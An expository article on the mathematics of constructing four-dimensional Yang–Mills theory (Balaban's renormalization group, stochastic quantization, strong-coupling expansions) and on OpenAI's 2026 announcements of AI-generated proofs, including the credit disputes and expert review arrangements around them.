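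A counting argument shows why the dimension matters. In a free theory, the correlation function of four points is a sum of products of two-point functions. Let $U_4$ be the difference between the true four-point function $S_4$ and that sum, for points about $L$ lattice spacings apart. Aizenman expressed correlations through random paths that join the points in pairs, and showed that $U_4$ is at most a constant times the expected number of places where two such paths meet. There are about $L^d$ candidate places in $d$ dimensions, and each costs two extra correlation factors of at most about $1/L^{d-2}$. So, roughly,

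$$\frac{|U_4|}{S_4} \lesssim L^d\left(\frac{1}{L^{d-2}}\right)^2 = L^{4-d}.$$

In the continuum limit, a fixed physical distance contains more and more lattice spacings, so $L$ goes to infinity. In five dimensions the bound falls like $1/L$, so the interaction disappears. The bound stays constant in four dimensions and therefore doesn't determine whether the interaction disappears there.

Aizenman and Duminil-Copin (2019), in *Marginal triviality of the scaling limits of critical 4D Ising and $\phi_4^4$*, found the missing factor. Two paths in four dimensions that meet once usually meet many more times, at many different length scales. The expected number of meetings can therefore stay constant while the probability of any meeting goes to zero. This improves the bound by a power of $\ln L$, which is just enough to prove triviality. The theorem holds for arbitrarily strong $\varphi^4$ couplings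 and for every limit of the standard lattice models in which the two-point function vanishes at large distances.

The other simple scalar theories also seemed unpromising. Jaffe and Witten note that the classical energy has no lower bound with a cubic interaction, and that powers above the fourth are more singular than $\varphi^4$. It was reasonable to suspect that no interacting theory exists in four dimensions.

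Yang–Mills theory escapes this fate because of asymptotic freedom. In the lowest-order approximation, if the $\varphi^4$ coupling on the lattice is $\lambda_0$, the effective coupling $\lambda$ at a distance of $L$ spacings satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\lambda_0} + b\ln L$$

for some positive constant $b$. Even with an infinite $\lambda_0$, the effective coupling is at most $1/(b\ln L)$, which goes to zero in the continuum limit. In SU(3) Yang–Mills theory the sign is reversed:

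$$\frac{1}{g^2} = \frac{1}{g_0^2} - 0.139\ln L .$$

We can choose $g_0$ to get whatever effective coupling we want. For example, getting $g^2 = 1$ at a distance of a million spacings requires $1/g_0^2 = 1 + 0.139\times 13.8 \approx 2.92$, or $g_0^2 \approx 0.34$.

### Balaban's renormalization-group programme

The mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban set out to turn this reasoning into a proof. Between 1984 and 1989 he published about a dozen papers on it, first in three dimensions and then in four. He started from Wilson's lattice theory on a torus and averaged away the short-distance fluctuations in stages, until the lattice spacing reached a fixed physical length. Each stage produces an effective action, which describes the same theory on a coarser lattice. He wanted a single bound on the final effective action that would hold however fine the original lattice was.

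Dimock (2011), in *The Renormalization Group According to Balaban I*, explains the method using the simpler $\varphi^4$ theory in three dimensions. Divide the lattice into cubic blocks with $\ell$ sites on a side, and let $(Q\varphi)(y)$ be the average of $\varphi$ over the block centred at $y$. If $\rho_0(\varphi)$ is the original weight, the weight of a field $\Phi$ on the coarser lattice is

$$\rho_1(\Phi) = \text{const}\times\int \exp\Big(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_y |\Phi(y) - (Q\varphi)(y)|^2\Big)\,\rho_0(\varphi)\,d\varphi ,$$

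where $\alpha$ is any positive number. The exponential keeps each $\Phi(y)$ close to the corresponding block average, and the integral adds up everything that $\varphi$ can do inside the blocks. With the right constant, the total integral of the weight does not change, so no information about $Z$ is lost. One then shrinks the coarse lattice back to unit spacing and repeats the step.

Each step is manageable because the exponential acts as a mass term, which the theory itself lacks. Once we fix the block averages, a fluctuation in one block affects other blocks by an amount that decays exponentially with distance. For a given $\Phi$, we find the field that minimizes the exponent and integrate over the fluctuations around it with a convergent expansion.

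Balaban averaged the gauge field by comparing products of matrices along paths joining neighbouring blocks and combining them in a way that respects the gauge symmetry. A plain average would not work, because the average of several SU($N$) matrices is usually not an SU($N$) matrix, and matrices on different links change differently under a gauge transformation. He also had to fix the gauge differently in different regions and at different length scales. Jaffe and Witten describe these choices of gauge as central to the work.

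#### Small and large fields

The expansion around the minimum is accurate only when the fluctuations are small. At weak coupling, a plaquette matrix $U_p$ typically differs from the identity by an amount of order $g$. A region is called small-field if this difference is less than $g\,p$ for every plaquette in it, where the factor $p$ is a power of $\ln(1/g^2)$. In such a region, the expansion shows that the effective action is again close to a Yang–Mills action, with a slightly larger coupling and small corrections.

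In a large-field region, a crude estimate is enough. Wilson's action for one plaquette is the squared size of $U_p - 1$ divided by $g^2$, so a plaquette that crosses the threshold has a weight of at most $e^{-p^2}$. With $p = (\ln(1/g^2))^2$, this bound falls faster than any power of $g$ as $g$ goes to zero. At $g^2 = 0.1$, for example, $p \approx 5.3$ and the bound is less than one in a trillion.

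The full average includes fields that are small in some places and large in others, so it is a sum over every way of dividing the lattice into small-field and large-field regions. If each of $n$ independent cubes contributes 1 when its field is small and a tiny number $\delta$ when it is large, the sum is $(1+\delta)^n \approx e^{\delta n}$, which only shifts the energy density by a constant. In the actual theory, the cubes interact and the large-field regions of one step remain in the next, which accounts for much of the proof's length. *The Renormalization Group According to Balaban II* (2012) shows for the scalar theory that the large-field factor is small enough to control the whole sum.

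#### The bound and what it leaves out

For the scalar model, the method gives a bound on the normalizing integral $Z$ in a box of volume $V$:

$$e^{-cV} \le \frac{Z}{Z_{\text{free}}} \le e^{cV}.$$

Here $Z_{\text{free}}$ is the same integral without the interaction, and the constant $c$ does not depend on the lattice spacing. *The Renormalization Group According to Balaban III* (2013) completes this proof. Glimm and Jaffe had already proved the upper bound by other means, so Dimock aimed to make the method readable.

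Mathematicians call such a result ultraviolet stability. In a paper on electromagnetism with a charged scalar field, Balaban et al. define it as estimates, uniform in the lattice spacing, on both $Z$ and the correlation functions in a finite volume. Balaban proved bounds of this kind for the effective actions of three-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, but not for the correlation functions of gauge-invariant observables. The Osterwalder–Schrader axioms concern these correlation functions, and Jaffe and Witten named them as the next task.

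Experts disagree about how far he got in four dimensions. *Construction of $YM_{4}$ with an infrared cutoff* (Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor, 1992) calls his programme the only completed one and says that the effective action remains bounded as the lattice spacing shrinks. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (Bringmann, Cao and colleagues, 2026) says only that he made progress towards ultraviolet stability. On either account the continuum limit remained unfinished, because a bound on the effective action supports only a compactness argument, which Jaffe and Witten do not accept on its own.

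It is also hard to relate averages of the blocked field to a loop or a curvature in the continuum, because the blocked field on the coarse lattice is a complicated function of the original one. Bringmann and colleagues note that this relation is unclear even for pure Yang–Mills theory in two dimensions, where mathematicians have the continuum theory and could compare. They nevertheless thought that a better understanding of Balaban's papers might lead to further progress, and they mention in a footnote that OpenAI's newly announced construction builds partly on those papers.

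Few people could build on these results earlier. They are spread over many long papers, and Magnen and colleagues found it very difficult to check that all the arguments fit together. Dimock says others were slow to take up the approach because of the papers' length.

### A second construction in a finite box

Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor worked on the same problem without a lattice. They considered pure SU(2) theory in a finite volume and removed waves of very high momentum. This cutoff breaks gauge symmetry, so they added correction terms to the action to restore it. They wanted the correlation functions of the potential $A$ itself, which Balaban's method does not give. Since $A$ changes under gauge transformations, they first had to pick one representative of each set of gauge-equivalent fields.

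Many convenient gauge-fixing rules run into Gribov ambiguities, meaning that for large fields they can select several equivalent versions of the same field instead of one. Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor reviewed these ambiguities in *Rigorous results on the ultraviolet limit of non-Abelian gauge theories*. They chose the axial gauge, in which the time component $A_0$ is zero. The curvature components that involve time then reduce to $\partial_0 A_m$, without any nonlinear term, and the action is a sum of two parts that are never negative.

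This helps with large fields. If $\lambda$ is the coupling in front of the nonlinear terms, the cutoff alone only limits $A$ to sizes of order $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda A$ is of order 1 and an expansion in $\lambda$ is useless. Combining the cutoff with the positivity of the axial gauge reduces the probable size of $A$ to about $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so $\lambda A$ is only about $\sqrt{\lambda}$. But calculations in the axial gauge are badly behaved for small fields, so the construction uses another gauge there. This second gauge depends on the large, slowly varying background fields, and much of the paper deals with the side effects of this dependence.

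They conclude that the correlation functions have a limit as the momentum cutoff goes to infinity, and that this limit satisfies the Slavnov identities, which express gauge symmetry as relations between correlation functions. The paper is closer to a detailed outline than to a full proof, and they say that it omits some details of the convergence argument. They leave out fields with non-trivial topology and do not construct the gauge-invariant observables. They sketch a possible proof of reflection positivity, but they could not check the full set of axioms in a finite box.

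They did not try to enlarge the box either. The coupling grows with distance, so in a large enough box it would leave the weak range where every step of the argument works. No solvable model of the strongly coupled theory existed to expand around. Balaban's method has the same limitation, because each averaging step increases the coupling.

### Two dimensions

Pure Yang–Mills theory is exactly solvable in two dimensions because the plaquette matrices on a lattice in the plane are independent random variables. A $d$-dimensional lattice has $d$ links per site, and a gauge transformation at each site can remove one of them. In two dimensions this leaves one free matrix and one plaquette per site. In four dimensions there are three free matrices and six plaquettes per site, so the plaquettes constrain one another.

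With independent plaquettes, the matrix around a large loop is a product of independent random matrices. One can choose the lattice action so that cutting every plaquette into smaller ones leaves the distribution around the large loop exactly the same. The continuum limit then requires no estimates at all, because refining the lattice changes nothing. For SU(3), the average trace around a simple loop of area $\mathcal{A}$, divided by 3, is

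$$e^{-2g^2\mathcal{A}/3}.$$

Physicists call such an exponential decay with area an area law and associate it with quark confinement. Wilson argued that the expectation value of a loop with sides $R$ and $T$ contains a factor $e^{-V(R)T}$, where $V(R)$ is the energy of a quark and an antiquark held a distance $R$ apart. Under an area law, this energy is proportional to $R$, so pulling the pair apart completely would take infinite energy. In two dimensions, the area law holds at every coupling.

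Two-dimensional Yang–Mills theory is no longer exactly solvable once it includes matter. On 3 November 2026, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, Bringmann and colleagues posted the first construction of the two-dimensional theory with a non-commuting group and a Higgs field. They constructed it on a torus.

### Stochastic quantization

They used a method that Giorgio Parisi and Yongshi Wu proposed in 1981. Instead of defining the average over fields directly, one lets a field evolve in an additional, fictitious time $t$ according to

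$$\partial_t A = -\tfrac12\nabla S(A) + \xi .$$

The first term pushes the field towards lower action, and $\xi$ is random noise, independent at every point and time. For finitely many variables, this process settles into the distribution proportional to $e^{-S}$. In field theory, if the equation has solutions for all times and leaves exactly one distribution unchanged, one can define the quantum theory by that distribution.

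The noise makes solutions so rough that products like $A^b_\mu A^c_\nu$ again have no meaning without subtractions. Martin Hairer's theory of regularity structures, published in 2014, provided a systematic way to make these subtractions. In gauge theory, the action also does not change along gauge transformations, so the first term does not smooth the field in those directions. Adding a term that moves the field only between equivalent versions of itself makes the equation tractable without affecting gauge-invariant quantities.

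Ajay Chandra, Ilya Chevyrev, Hairer and Hao Shen solved the resulting equation in two dimensions in *Langevin dynamic for the 2D Yang-Mills measure* (2020), and later in three dimensions with a Higgs field. Their solutions exist for a short time, and they could not rule out that a solution becomes infinite soon afterwards. The Yang–Mills equation has no term like the $-\varphi^3$ that prevents this in the $\varphi^4$ theory. Without noise, that term brings any starting field, however large, below $1/\sqrt{2t}$ by time $t$.

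Chevyrev and Shen avoided this problem in 2023 for pure Yang–Mills theory on a two-dimensional torus. They already had the right distribution from the lattice, and used it to show that solutions exist for all time and that the equation preserves no other distribution. In three dimensions, nobody had a distribution to start from. These techniques don't work in four dimensions because they need the nonlinear terms to shrink as a power of the distance at short distances, and asymptotic freedom makes them shrink only logarithmically.

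### Lattice theories at strong coupling

The lattice theory can also be studied without taking any limit. Chatterjee's *Yang-Mills for probabilists* (2018) sets out the main open questions as problems about random matrices on a grid. He also found the leading behaviour of the free energy, essentially $\ln Z$ per site, for U($N$) theories in three and four dimensions at weak coupling, and it agrees with that of a Gaussian theory. More recently he proved that a simplified SU(2) theory with a Higgs field has a continuum limit in any dimension from two upwards, but he let the coupling go to zero so quickly that the limit is free. Bruce Driver had proved convergence in 1987 for four-dimensional electromagnetism without charges, which is also free.

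At strong coupling much more is possible. In 1978 Osterwalder and Seiler proved that lattice theories with any compact gauge group have a mass gap there, and that the SU($N$) theories have an area law. The idea behind the area law is simple. When $g$ is large, the weight $e^{-S}$ is close to 1 and one can expand it in powers of $1/g^2$. The average of a single random SU($N$) matrix is zero, so a term contributes to the average around a loop only if plaquettes from the expansion cover a surface bounded by the loop. In SU(3), each plaquette costs a factor of about $1/(3g^2)$. A loop that encloses $n$ plaquettes then has an average of about

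$$\left(\frac{1}{3g^2}\right)^{n} = e^{-n\ln(3g^2)} .$$

Since $n$ is the area divided by $a^2$, the string tension (the energy per unit length of a separated quark pair) is $\ln(3g^2)/a^2$.

This formula has no sensible continuum limit. At fixed $g$, the string tension and the mass gap both go to infinity as $a$ goes to zero. To keep the tension finite, $g$ must shrink so that the tension in lattice units falls like $(a\Lambda)^2 = e^{-14.4/g^2}$. But the expansion requires a large $g$, and its leading term $\ln(3g^2)$ is negative when $g^2$ is below 1/3.

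For U(3) in four dimensions, the theorem in Reservoir's *lgt* requires $g^2$ to be larger than 576, whereas simulations of SU(3) use values around 1. Other methods work at weaker couplings, but none reaches the weak couplings that the continuum limit needs.

The lattice theory's behaviour at strong coupling need not continue to weak coupling. The area law at strong coupling also holds for the U(1) theory in four dimensions, even though electromagnetism does not confine charges. Alan Guth showed in 1980 that the law fails there once the coupling is weak enough, and Fröhlich and Thomas Spencer gave a fully rigorous proof, so the U(1) theory has a phase transition in between. Simulations indicate that SU(3) has no such transition on the way to the continuum, but a proof has to exclude it. Chatterjee also points out that nobody knew whether the infinite-volume limit of the lattice theory is unique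 at weak coupling in more than two dimensions.

Balaban's block averaging works when the coupling $g$ is weak, and Osterwalder and Seiler's expansion works when it is strong, but neither method covers the intermediate range. If that range could be covered, one could start at weak coupling on a fine lattice and average in blocks until the coupling was strong enough for the expansion. The mass gap would then follow at large distances.

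### Expert judgement in early 2026

In March 2026, seven months before OpenAI's announcement, Douglas and colleagues briefly reviewed the problem in *Formalization of QFT*. They considered Balaban's work significant progress towards convergence in four dimensions, and reported a widespread belief that the theory could be constructed. But nobody had yet used the lattice to obtain a continuum theory that satisfies the axioms, derived the theory's long-distance properties, such as confinement and the mass gap, or shown that different lattice versions lead to the same physics. The review also lists pure Yang–Mills theory in three dimensions as open, although the coupling there weakens much faster at short distances than in four.

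## How OpenAI came to announce the result on 26 October 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, including the one on Yang–Mills theory. The model first solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about fluid flow. That proof drew OpenAI into a dispute over credit shortly before the company released its physics results.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

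The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, reports that it can. In the model's example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inward, becoming thinner, longer and faster, while its energy stays finite.

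The official problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one solves it. Statements A and B assert that a fluid with no external force always flows smoothly, either in all of space or in a periodic box. Statements C and D assert that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth external force. OpenAI's model proved C and D, which resolves the prize problem as written but leaves open whether a flow can break down with no external force.

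OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and describes it as significantly more capable than its GPT-6 Astra model. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on the rest. They ran many copies of it as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Each group received its own variant of a problem. For example, some groups tried to prove that fluids always flow smoothly, while others tried to disprove this.

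The researchers also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can break down even without an external force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It also used its coding tool Codex to share the most useful ideas from each group with the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

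The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on Navier–Stokes, enough to fill about a million long books. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumour concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. According to Buckmaster's account, summarized in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the two had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They had in fact solved a version of the Euler problem with an external force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they did this first.

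Both sides agree that OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing about the pair's work, but they disagree about how much that work helped. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed into a research direction it learned about from the pair. He had put all the project's drafts into Codex, so he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says it did not answer his question about training. "I do not know whether our data was used," he wrote in a passage quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, adding that he was not accusing anyone.

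OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it became public. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

The difference between the two Euler results is some evidence against direct copying, since a proof that relies on an external force does not yield a proof without that force. But a rumour can help even if it conveys no mathematics, because knowing that someone else has succeeded makes it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on a problem.

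They also disagreed about authorship. OpenAI says that after checking its proof, it contacted the pair and offered to publish at the same time and recognize their priority. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish or to let him write a paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

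### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger batch of mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) reports that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 problems. One paper, on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, sharpens estimates of how many prime numbers lie below a given number, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). The method was much simpler than in September. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

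OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). That left roughly 400 papers for people to check by hand, and the same source could produce hundreds more. The Association for Human Mathematics protested the release.

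OpenAI says it next changed its method because of feedback from academic communities. According to DoNews, it then asked outside experts to understand and verify the proofs, explain them in readable form, check which earlier work the proofs relied on, and decide how to make the material public. These tasks suggest that the feedback included complaints about credit, the subject of the September dispute, and about the October release, which had left other people to do most of the reading and checking.

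### The three results of 26 October

The announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, covered one result each in mathematics, computer science and physics.

#### Waves and the Kakeya conjecture

The mathematical result limits how strongly waves can concentrate. Take a wave in $d$ dimensions that starts at rest with the shape $f(x)$ and has wavelengths of about $1/N$. Let $u(x,t)$ be its height at a later time $t$. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, includes the statement that for $p = 2d/(d-1)$ and any positive $\varepsilon$,

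$$\int_1^2\!\int |u(x,t)|^p\,dx\,dt \;\le\; C_\varepsilon\, N^{\varepsilon}\int |f(x)|^p\,dx .$$

The constant $C_\varepsilon$ does not depend on $N$. The average over time is essential because a thin spherical wave that converges on its centre can make the integral over space $N$ times larger than at the start, but only for a time of about $1/N$. According to the conjecture, no arrangement of waves can keep up such a concentration for long. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved it in two dimensions, and OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension.

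This also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture says it must still have full dimension $d$. Thickening each segment into a beam of width $\delta$ shows the connection with waves. There are about $\delta^{-(d-1)}$ distinguishable directions, and each beam has volume about $\delta^{d-1}$, so the volumes add up to about 1. If all the beams fitted into a region of volume $\delta^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ positive, a typical point there would lie in about $\delta^{-\alpha}$ of them. Short waves can travel along narrow beams, so they could then concentrate in that region for longer than the local smoothing conjecture allows. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. DoNews reports that the new result also proves Elias Stein's restriction conjecture,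 a central problem about Fourier transforms on curved surfaces.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) uses switches to describe the puzzle that the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns. There are $n$ switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ attempts, which for 300 switches is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially.

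In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some positive constant $c$, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest puzzles. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assume this conjecture. OpenAI's model refuted it with a method that needs fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps for every positive $c$, once $n$ is large enough.

The method has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its faster version tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables or clauses (switches or rules), a number with more than 39,000 digits. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result also does not prove that P equals NP. That would require a method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. A running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$,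 for example, would refute the hypothesis but still grow faster than any such power.

According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic announced its own refutation of the conjecture on the same day. Anthropic's algorithm is faster than an exhaustive search only for puzzles with more than $10^{10000}$ variables.

#### Quantum field theory

The physics result is a series of existence proofs for larger and larger theories. It starts with pure Yang–Mills theory, continues with QCD, and ends with a grand unified theory, which combines the forces of the Standard Model into one at very short distances. OpenAI lists the result under the heading "Existence of quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model". A completion is a larger theory that looks like the Standard Model at the distances experiments can reach but also makes sense at arbitrarily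 short ones.

### Shepherds and release terms

OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to understand the results. The shepherds recommended a different release strategy for each of the three results. The experts on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and on quantum field theory chose almost opposite approaches.

Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, led the work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and recruited the two people who had proposed it. Impagliazzo told 许 that OpenAI's first version was completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publishing everything. Voss dates the central discovery to 16 October. If that date applies to OpenAI's proof, the group had at most ten days to prepare the clearer version.

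In physics, OpenAI took its claim to Gross's committee, which had "neither expected nor solicited" it, according to Michael Douglas and colleagues. Two of the committee's members, Jaffe and Douglas, had already written about what a proof would have to establish. The other members, besides Gross, were the theoretical physicists Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The committee decided to check the material before distributing it.

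The table compares the two arrangements, using the accounts by 许, Popular AI and Douglas and colleagues.

| | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Quantum field theory |
|---|---|---|
| Shepherds | Williams, with Impagliazzo and Paturi | Gross (chair), Douglas, Jaffe, Klebanov and Nekrasov |
| Proof material | Manuscript and Lean files public by 27 October | Withheld for review, with the last of it released on 25 November |
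| Payment and secrecy | No payment and no confidentiality agreement | Not mentioned in the committee's statement of 25 November |
| Next steps | A fully readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and a meeting in person in 2027 | Written assessments, more expert reviewers and meetings without fixed dates |

The difference is partly due to the subjects. The Exponential Time Hypothesis takes one sentence to state, so an outsider can check whether a formal theorem contradicts it. Szeider did so within weeks and found that the Lean theorem gives a weaker bound than the manuscript, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Yang–Mills theory has no equally short definition, so publishing the Lean files at once would have let anyone confirm that the proof was valid, but not that it was about Yang–Mills theory.

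### Manuscripts as raw research data

OpenAI wrote that the manuscripts "are best understood as a form of raw research data", which the shepherds' groups would turn into scientific understanding. A telescope's raw images may contain a new planet, but astronomers still have to remove the instrument's errors and work out what the images show. Similarly, a proof that only a computer has checked may be correct before anyone knows which of its ideas are new, where the others came from, or whether a shorter argument would work.

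This is a fair description of a manuscript that Impagliazzo found unreadable, but it fits less well with how OpenAI presented the results. Astronomers do not usually announce a planet when they release the raw images, whereas OpenAI announced "three new discoveries" while outside experts still had much of the explaining and checking to do, unpaid in the case of computer science. Even if the manuscripts were data, OpenAI still had a duty to cite earlier work, and Douglas and colleagues later found that the Yang–Mills submission did not properly credit the work it built on.

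### The origin of the physics proof

Much less is known about how the model found the Yang–Mills proof than about its work on Navier–Stokes. The September effort must have included Yang–Mills theory, because the problem was still open. But OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes once they had solved the Euler problem, so the first attempt at Yang–Mills probably had its full resources for only a few days. Work on all the problems used about 300 billion tokens, including 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. There is no breakdown by problem for the remaining 170 billion or so.

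The October proof may have come from that attempt or from a later run. OpenAI was still training the model in September, and switched its agents to a newer version partway through the Navier–Stokes effort. The physics result differs from the prize problem by including quarks and lacking the mass gap, so the later prompts may also have been different. The committee's statement of 25 November gives no dates, prompts or computing costs.

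Others also used AI on the problem. Alpöge made a separate attempt with the mathematician Ethan Sussman, in a repository called "Yang--Mills-LLM-experiment". Douglas and colleagues offered to look at other work on the four-dimensional theory, and by 25 November they had received several submissions, whose authors they did not name. They promised to publish an assessment of any submission they chose to review, and said its authors could publish it themselves at any time.

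## How the proof constructs the theory

OpenAI's proof for pure Yang–Mills theory has a Lean version and a prose version. The prose version is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026). For comparison, the last paper in Balaban's series is 38 pages long, going by the bibliography of *A PDE approach to the 2D Yang-Mills measure* (2026). The committee began posting files on GitHub on 10 November, with a part still missing, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026). It posted the rest on 25 November.

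The main theorem is that pure Yang–Mills theory exists as a quantum theory on continuous four-dimensional space-time. Bringmann and colleagues describe the proof as a construction of the continuum limit that builds in part on Balaban's work. The committee's statements of 3 and 25 November give no further detail about the method, such as the gauge groups, the regularization (the device that first makes the average over fields finite), the observables or the estimates. A complete proof has to specify all of these, so the proof files are the place to look for them.

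The link to Balaban is still informative because mathematicians know where his programme stopped and what was missing. The estimates below come from his programme and from other standard methods of constructive field theory. OpenAI's proof may obtain some of them differently.

### Gauge groups

Every compact simple group provides the finite lattice integrals and asymptotic freedom that a construction of Balaban's kind needs. The construction also treats small fields as ordinary numbers, which works because any such group is approximately flat near the identity. The constants get worse for larger groups but do not depend on the lattice spacing. There is therefore no obvious reason why the method should not extend beyond SU(3), although a formal theorem covers only the groups included in its statement.

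A proof for SU(2) on a torus does not automatically cover SO(3), the group of ordinary rotations. The two groups look the same near the identity, so their theories have the same classical equations. But a rotation by 360 degrees, which is the identity in SO(3), corresponds to minus the identity in SU(2). As a result, the SO(3) theory on a torus includes twisted fields that have no counterpart in the SU(2) theory.

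### The starting point and the observables

A proof that builds on Balaban's estimates would most naturally start where he did, from Wilson's lattice theory on a torus.

The next choice is which quantities to follow as the spacing $a$ shrinks. Wilson's loops are the obvious candidates, but they have no useful limit in four dimensions. At weak coupling, the average trace around a loop of length $\ell$ is proportional to about

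$$e^{-c\,g^2\ell/a},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. A hundred halvings of the spacing multiply $\ell/a$ by about $10^{30}$ and reduce $g^2$ only from 1 to 0.094, so the average goes to zero. One has to divide out this factor or smooth the loop. The Clay problem instead asks for local operators such as the squared curvature, which need subtractions of their own.

A standard way to get at correlation functions is to add sources to the action. Let $O(x)$ be an observable near the point $x$, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be two small numbers. Define

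$$Z(J_1,J_2)=\int e^{-S+J_1O(x)+J_2O(y)} .$$

Differentiating $\ln Z$ once with respect to each source $J$ and then setting both sources to zero gives $\langle O(x)O(y)\rangle-\langle O(x)\rangle\langle O(y)\rangle$. How $Z$ depends on the sources therefore determines the correlations.

Bounds of the type Balaban proved are far too loose for this. Suppose that $Z$, divided by a suitable reference value, lies between $e^{-cV}$ and $e^{cV}$ in a box of volume $V$, both with and without sources. Then the ratio of the two integrals lies between $e^{-2cV}$ and $e^{2cV}$. With $c=1$ and $V=100$, this range runs from about $10^{-87}$ to $10^{87}$, which is too wide to determine the effect of a source at a single point. A construction has to carry the sources through each averaging step as extra terms in the effective action and show that their influence stays local.

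### One averaging step in one dimension

Each averaging step replaces a lattice by one with twice the spacing. The mechanism is easiest to see for a scalar field on a chain of sites, with the energy

$$E=\sum_i(\varphi_{i+1}-\varphi_i)^2 .$$

This field is massless. If we push one site up and hold it there, the rest of the chain eventually rises too, because shifting every site equally doesn't change the energy. Distant sites influence one another strongly, so we cannot integrate over one part of the chain at a time.

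Now group the sites into pairs and hold the average of each pair fixed at a value $\Phi_j$. The two sites in a pair can then only move in opposite directions, so their values are $\Phi_j-\zeta_j$ and $\Phi_j+\zeta_j$. If all the averages are equal, the energy becomes

$$E=\sum_j\left[4\zeta_j^2+(\zeta_j+\zeta_{j+1})^2\right]=\sum_j\left[6\zeta_j^2+2\zeta_j\zeta_{j+1}\right].$$

The term $6\zeta_j^2$ acts as a mass. If $\zeta_0$ is pushed away from zero, the other pairs settle at values satisfying $6\zeta_j+\zeta_{j-1}+\zeta_{j+1}=0$. The solution that decays with distance is $\zeta_j=\mu^{|j|}\zeta_0$, where $\mu^2+6\mu+1=0$, so $\mu=-3+2\sqrt2\approx-0.17$. The disturbance shrinks by a factor of 5.8 from each pair to the next, so ten pairs away it is about 50 million times smaller.

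Now suppose that the averages rise by the same amount $D$ from one pair to the next. If every pair has the same $\zeta$, the energy per pair is $4\zeta^2+(D-2\zeta)^2$, which is smallest at $\zeta=D/4$. The sites then lie on a straight line, rising by $D/2$ at each step. Balaban calls such a minimizing field the background field. Its energy is $D^2/2$ per pair, which has the same form as the original energy with a different coefficient. Fluctuations $\eta_j=\zeta_j-D/4$ around it add an energy of $6\eta_j^2+2\eta_j\eta_{j+1}$ per pair. This does not depend on $D$, so integrating over the fluctuations gives a constant.

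In Yang–Mills theory the last part changes, because the field interacts with itself and the fluctuations feel the background. To imitate this, replace the mass term 6 by $6+sF^2$, where $F$ is the curvature of the background and $s$ is a small number. For a single fluctuation $\eta$,

$$\int e^{-(6+sF^2)\eta^2}\,d\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{6+sF^2}} .$$

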